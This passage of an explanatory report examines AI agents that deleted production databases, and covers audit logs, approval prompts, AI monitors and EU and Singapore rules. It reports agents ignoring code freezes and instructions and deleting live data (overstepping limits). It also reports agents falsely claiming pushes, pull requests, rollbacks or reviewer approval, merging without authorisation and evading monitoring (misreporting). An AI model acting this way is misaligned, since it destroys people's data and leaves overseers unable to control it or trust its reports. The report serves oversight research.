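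| Replit | Yes | No | Disregarded the freeze | Yes, it could change live data during a freeze |
| DataTalks.Club | No, it announced the command | Yes, he approved removing duplicates | Disregarded the limit to duplicates, perhaps unknowingly | Yes, it could delete the live platform |
| OpenClaw | Yes | No | Lost one instruction, then ignored others | Yes, it could delete when asked only to suggest |
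| Kiro | Unclear | Unclear | No sign of this | Yes, according to Amazon |
| Anthropic's website cases | Not from the sites' owners | Unclear | Worked around restrictions in some cases | Yes, in some cases |

Excessive access is the most consistent cause. It determines how much damage an agent's wrong step can do, though it doesn't make the agent choose that step. A token limited to web domains would have blocked the agent's request to Railway. The agent might then have searched for another token, so narrow access works best when the agent can't reach broader credentials.

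An agent's access is hard to narrow when the things it should delete are stored with the things it should keep. Grigorev wanted the agent to remove duplicates from the same cloud account that held the course platform, so permission to delete the duplicates could easily cover the platform too. Separate accounts would have helped, and he is now considering them for the new site.

A technical block would have worked in both Yue's and Lemkin's cases. A file of lasting rules could have kept Yue's instruction in the prompt, but it wouldn't have helped Lemkin, whose agent apparently had the instruction and deleted the database anyway.

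More approval prompts would have been a less certain remedy. Grigorev read the agent's description of what it intended to do and agreed to it, and he would probably have agreed again if asked a second time. He needed a list of what the command would delete.

### The agents' own explanations

Crane subtitled his post "It Confessed in Writing". When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as the agent's testimony. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises some scepticism because part of the story comes from the chatbot.

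The scepticism is justified because a language model has no dependable way to report what caused its earlier choice. When it gets such a question, it produces a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which in this case included an angry user and a set of broken rules. That answer may be correct. Railway confirmed the command, the token and the deletion, but the claim that the agent had guessed depends on the confession.

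The Replit agent's explanation sounds even more human. Tom's Hardware quotes it as writing that it "panicked instead of thinking". People often explain their mistakes this way, and a model trained on human writing can produce the phrase whether or not anything like panic occurred. Lemkin could check the agent's claim about whether a rollback would work, and that claim was wrong.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is more useful, but it can mislead. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in the environment that it was not. An investigator can use such statements as leads and check them against the commands the agent ran.

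### The runs that nobody reports

Incident reports can't show how often agents cause this kind of damage, because nobody publishes a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose five companies lose a live database to an agent in one year. The published reports would look the same whether agents had access to live databases in 10,000 runs that year or in ten million. The rate of loss would be one in 2,000 in the first case, high enough that many companies would reasonably forbid such work, and one in two million in the second.

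Longer lists of incidents don't solve this. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but that number depends on who reports cases and who looks for them. Dramatic losses also get more attention than small ones. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, whereas a developer who loses an afternoon's work to an agent may tell nobody.

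The reports also leave out most of the times approval worked. If a person reads a prompt, sees `volumeDelete` and refuses, there is no incident to report. Grigorev's decision to stop the first Terraform run is on record only because a worse mistake followed an hour later. A collection of failures therefore can't show whether approval prompts usually fail, or which kind of prompt prevents the most harm.

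Researchers can estimate how often agents misbehave if they study a set of sessions instead of a set of accidents. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting success in about 2% of them and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2%. In some of these cases, agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Such behaviour often does no lasting damage, so these figures aren't accident rates.

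## Audit logs: what they show and what the law requires

A log of an agent's tool calls shows who approved them only if the software also saved each approval and linked it to the actions it covered. Even a good log helps only if a reviewer finds the important entries, and both human and model reviewers often miss them.

### What an audit log should contain

An investigator who asks "who approved this?" needs the following:

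- the user's request, in the user's own words
- every version of the plan, and which version the person approved
- the exact tool call, with its arguments, and its result
- the person, rule, timer or automated reviewer that allowed the call
- the times of the request for approval, the answer and the action
- a link from the action to the approval that covered it

AWS recommends a similar record for each human decision: the reviewer's identity, when they received and answered the request, the operation, the decision and any escalation. From the two times, an investigator can tell if a reviewer approved a long script in four seconds. AWS also advises companies to store the material for the reviewer, including the proposed action and its possible consequences, before sending the request. An investigator can then check what information the reviewer had.

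The record of an approval may be split between two logs. In one AWS design, the reviewer clicks a button in an approval application, and the application sends the answer to the workflow software using its own credentials. The workflow's history shows that an approval arrived, but the company needs the application's log to find out who gave it.

Here is an entry for the added step in the invented customer-table example, assuming a standing permission let it run. `psql` is a program that sends commands to a database.

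| Field | Entry |
| :- | :- |
| Request | "Move the customer table to the new host and remove what is no longer needed" (user 14, 10:02) |
| Plan | Version 1, four lines, approved by user 14 at 10:06 |
| Plan line, according to the agent | Line 1: copy the customer table to the new host |
| Tool call | No. 21 of 60: run `psql` to log in to the new host as `backup_job`, with the password from the backup job's settings |
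| Result | Login accepted |
| Time | 10:31:07 |
| Allowed by | Standing rule `Bash(psql *)`, written by user 9 on 3 March |
| Person asked about this call | None |
| Linked approval | The standing rule only. Plan version 1 doesn't name a login |

The entry identifies the credential but omits the password, since many people may be able to read the log. It also shows that user 9, who wrote the rule months earlier, had more to do with this login than user 14, who approved the plan.

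If the software had saved only the tool call, the result and the time, even a complete log of all 60 calls wouldn't show whether user 14 had agreed to the login, a rule had allowed it or the agent had bypassed a check. A log that marked all 60 calls "approved by user 14 at 10:06" would be worse, because it would attribute to her a decision she never made.

Logs designed for debugging can easily omit approvals. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a full trace for finding the cause of a failure. For each step, the trace includes the agent's name, everything the agent received, its output and, where available, the tool's name, arguments, results and status. It has no field for who authorised the step, so an approval would appear only if it was among the messages the agent received.

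### The agent's report about its own work

The scaffold records tool calls as it carries them out, but the agent writes its own closing report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 tool calls and found that these reports mention about one action in eleven. They also gave a model only the report from each session and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction of the log.

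In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. A short report is therefore not a sign that something went wrong.

Agents also made unsupported claims about actions other than testing. One reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote server, but the log contained only reading, editing and a status check. Another claimed to have created pull request 117, but it had only inspected test results and files. The logs supported other claims, such as one agent's report that it had committed the resolution of a merge conflict.

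When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to check agents' reports against logs automatically, it marked too many claims as supported. Of 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, the model marked 66 as supported by the log, while a person marked 36. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support.

Their finding that reports drift back towards an abandoned plan needs more caution than they give it. Their index is the share of the report's action types that appear in the same order in the plan, minus the share that appear in the same order in the log. Suppose an agent planned to read, write and run a test, but read twice and then wrote. If it reports reading, writing and running a test, all three steps match the plan and two match the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

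If the agent carries out its whole plan in order, however, every planned step is also in the log. The report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so the index can't be above zero, whatever the report contains. The further the agent departs from the plan, the higher the index can go. Some of the reported correlation (0.55) between departures and drift is therefore built into the measure. The unsupported claims that a person found by reading the logs don't depend on the index.

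### What people find when they read a trace

People who read the trace instead of the report also miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

The first appears to involve the same 12 people whom Mozannar and colleagues asked to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and price aquarium passes. They had the ordinary trace, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots, and found it repetitive and hard to return to. Among completed attempts, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong.

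In the failed pizza order, a participant had added two side dishes. The agent wrote that the cart held three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right total.

In the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a citation version explained the answer with links to evidence, and a specification listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers asked participants, eight of whom had also been in the first study, whether the agent's finished answers were correct.

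| Summary | Wrong answers that people caught | Right answers that people accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may help explain the flowchart's poor result. An agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price on a page.

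The third study tested a redesigned trace based on the specification. It marked the requirements with a green check, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with the redesign and half with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

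Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is only two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary trace and the redesign, so the improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers, not from catching more errors.

People caught errors faster with the redesign, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, their confidence in their judgement rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, both differences are uncertain. The green checks may have contributed to the false confidence, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the requirement still got a green check.

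An audit log with a polished summary could mislead an investigator in the same way. Any mark next to "copy matches original" should come from the comparison's output, and the space should be blank if the agent never ran the comparison.

### Choices that nobody put to the user

A monitor, meaning a model that reads an agent's work and looks for problems, might find the entries that deserve a person's attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test of this called AgentMonBench. It has three sets of 100 cases, all from software engineering:

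- **SpecGAP:** The researchers deleted a few rules from a document describing a program but left them in the code. The monitor has to find the rules that the document no longer mentions, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap:** They made five changes to a program that contradict its document but still pass its existing tests. The monitor has to find them. One example replaces a test for an exact match with a test for similar meaning.
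- **FeedbackTrace:** They took real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done, and cut each one off just before the objection. The monitor has to identify the decision that the agent should have put to the user, and cite the evidence.

FeedbackTrace comes closest to the problem of approval. In one example, an agent's end-of-session cleanup risked deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. The monitor's instructions state that a user who authorises a goal doesn't thereby approve every implementation choice they never mentioned. On that view, user 14's request would not cover the login with the backup job's credentials.

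Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors, first on the original material and then with their own method, which groups related evidence into a graph before the monitor reads it. Two other models scored the monitors' answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the best score any monitor achieved.

| Set | What the score measures | Original material | With the graph |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| SpecGAP | Finding the missing rules | 0.49 | 0.56 |
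| SilentSwap | Explaining the changes | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the decision | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Even the best monitor did only moderately well on FeedbackTrace, although it was told that every session contained such a decision. Monitors also did worse on long sessions. Three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of their answers for the shortest third of sessions, and 42% for the longest third.

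In workplace use, most sessions may contain nothing worth raising, so false alarms matter too. The researchers tested three monitors on 100 FeedbackTrace sessions, 50 of which contained something worth telling the user.

| Monitor | Flagged when warranted, original → graph | Flagged when not warranted, original → graph |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% |
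| GLM-5.3 | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna found most of the important decisions because it flagged nearly everything. GLM-5.3 with the graph was the most selective. If 10 of every 100 sessions contained a decision worth raising, it would flag about 5 of those and 14 of the other 90. A person could reasonably review 19 sessions instead of 100, but would miss about half of the important decisions.

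These results probably understate what monitors could do by December 2026. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or set it low, and stronger models are now available. FeedbackTrace also depends on what users noticed, so it can't include sessions where the agent made a choice the user would have disliked but never discovered.

Sun and colleagues also connected their method to Codex as a review tool and tried it on five research tasks adapted from publicly documented problems. In one, a plan called for reporting both accuracy and recall (the share of real cases that a classifier finds) without specifying which mattered more. Without the tool, Codex chose a setting that raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 but cut recall from 1.00 to 0.33, and explained its choice afterwards. With the tool, it asked the user first. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the tool and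 in none without it, but the researchers ran each task only once each way.

### Tracing a failure to one step

When a run ends badly, an investigator needs to know where it went wrong before deciding which approval to examine. Researchers have tried to automate this since 2025, when *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step.

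Later methods do better on the same logs. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how each step depends on earlier ones, finds the exact step in 46.0% of the failures from automatically generated systems and 29.1% of those from human-designed systems.

The newest results are much better on a later benchmark, Who&When Pro, where Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report 90.9% accuracy in *RecordRoute*. But when they trained and tested the same method on naturally occurring failures, using the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, it found the exact step only 27.1% of the time.

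The way researchers made the failures probably explains this. According to *ReCast* (2026), they built Who&When Pro by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. An advantage of this method is that the correct answer is known. But Xu and Gao (2026) show in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that the inserted errors can leave traces in the wording. They trained a simple classifier that looks at one step at a time, so it can't check whether a step contradicts an earlier one. It still found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in the two systems that recorded the agents' reasoning.

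In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning also stopped at the inserted error. Xu and Gao trained models on its logs that scored almost 100%, but the scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when they added plausible reasoning after the error. Duan and colleagues also score each step separately, largely from its wording, so their 90.9% result doesn't show that the method can trace a real mistake through a log.

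Errors are even harder to locate in long runs that failed naturally. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In one, a travel-planning agent treated nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. A later check corrected the food and activity budget but not the hotel cost, so the error remained in the final plan. The paper's own method found the exact step where the error occurred in 24.1% of all runs. On a smaller set of 200 runs, the best score was 31.5%, achieved with Kimi K3.

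People also disagree about which step caused a failure. When two annotators independently examined the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of the pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. A company should therefore be wary of disciplining someone because a model or a single investigator traced a failure to the step they approved.

Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of the cause. LongRCA Bench defines it as the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines it as the point at which failure became inevitable, so if another agent was supposed to catch the error, the cause is the step where that agent missed it. Suppose the customer-table agent deletes the wrong tables after a checking agent has approved its list of deletions. The cause is the mistake in the list under the first definition and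 the check under the second.

More complete logs make it easier to trace a failure to the step that caused it. On 220 natural failures, Chen and colleagues found that one method identified the exact step 30% of the time with full traces, but only 17% when they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system. They also judged that at least 21% of the failures in the original Who&When dataset can't be reliably traced, because those logs contain only what the agents wrote. Rerunning the system from a suspected step raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

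### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main rules on logs and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These are either systems for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education, credit, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, or AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as many medical devices. The classification depends mainly on what an agent is used for, not on how freely it acts. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while the agent that moves a customer table normally would not, even if it could delete the company's whole database.

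None of these rules applies yet. They were due to take effect for the Annex III uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed that date to 2 December 2027 and left the human oversight duties themselves unchanged, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought the EU time.

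Four articles of the law matter most for audit logs. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Main requirement for high-risk systems |
| :- | :- |
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works |
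| 14 | The design must let people oversee the system effectively, including by disregarding or reversing its output and by stopping it |
| 19 | The provider must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

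None of these articles generally requires a person to approve an agent's plan or its individual steps. A provider could use approval gates to satisfy Article 14, but it could also rely on monitoring and a way to stop the system, if that made oversight effective. Monitoring an agent effectively enough to stop it in time may be difficult. PocketOS's agent deleted the production database with a single request, so a stop button would have helped only if someone had anticipated the request.

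Article 14 requires approval of a result in one case. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum work. Article 12 also requires the logs of these remote identification systems to identify the people who checked the result. It does not require this for other high-risk systems, so a log could apparently satisfy Article 12 without showing who allowed a particular tool call.

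### What Singapore's framework recommends

Singapore addresses agents more directly in the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, voluntary guidance that its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. It advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as deleting data or making a payment. It also warns that people may trust an automated system too readily after it has worked well for a while.

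The framework therefore recommends approval of certain steps but doesn't legally require approval of any step or plan. A company that followed it would probably put a checkpoint before the deletion in line 4 of the customer-table plan. The agent would have to stop before using the backup job's credentials only if the company had thought to put a checkpoint there too.
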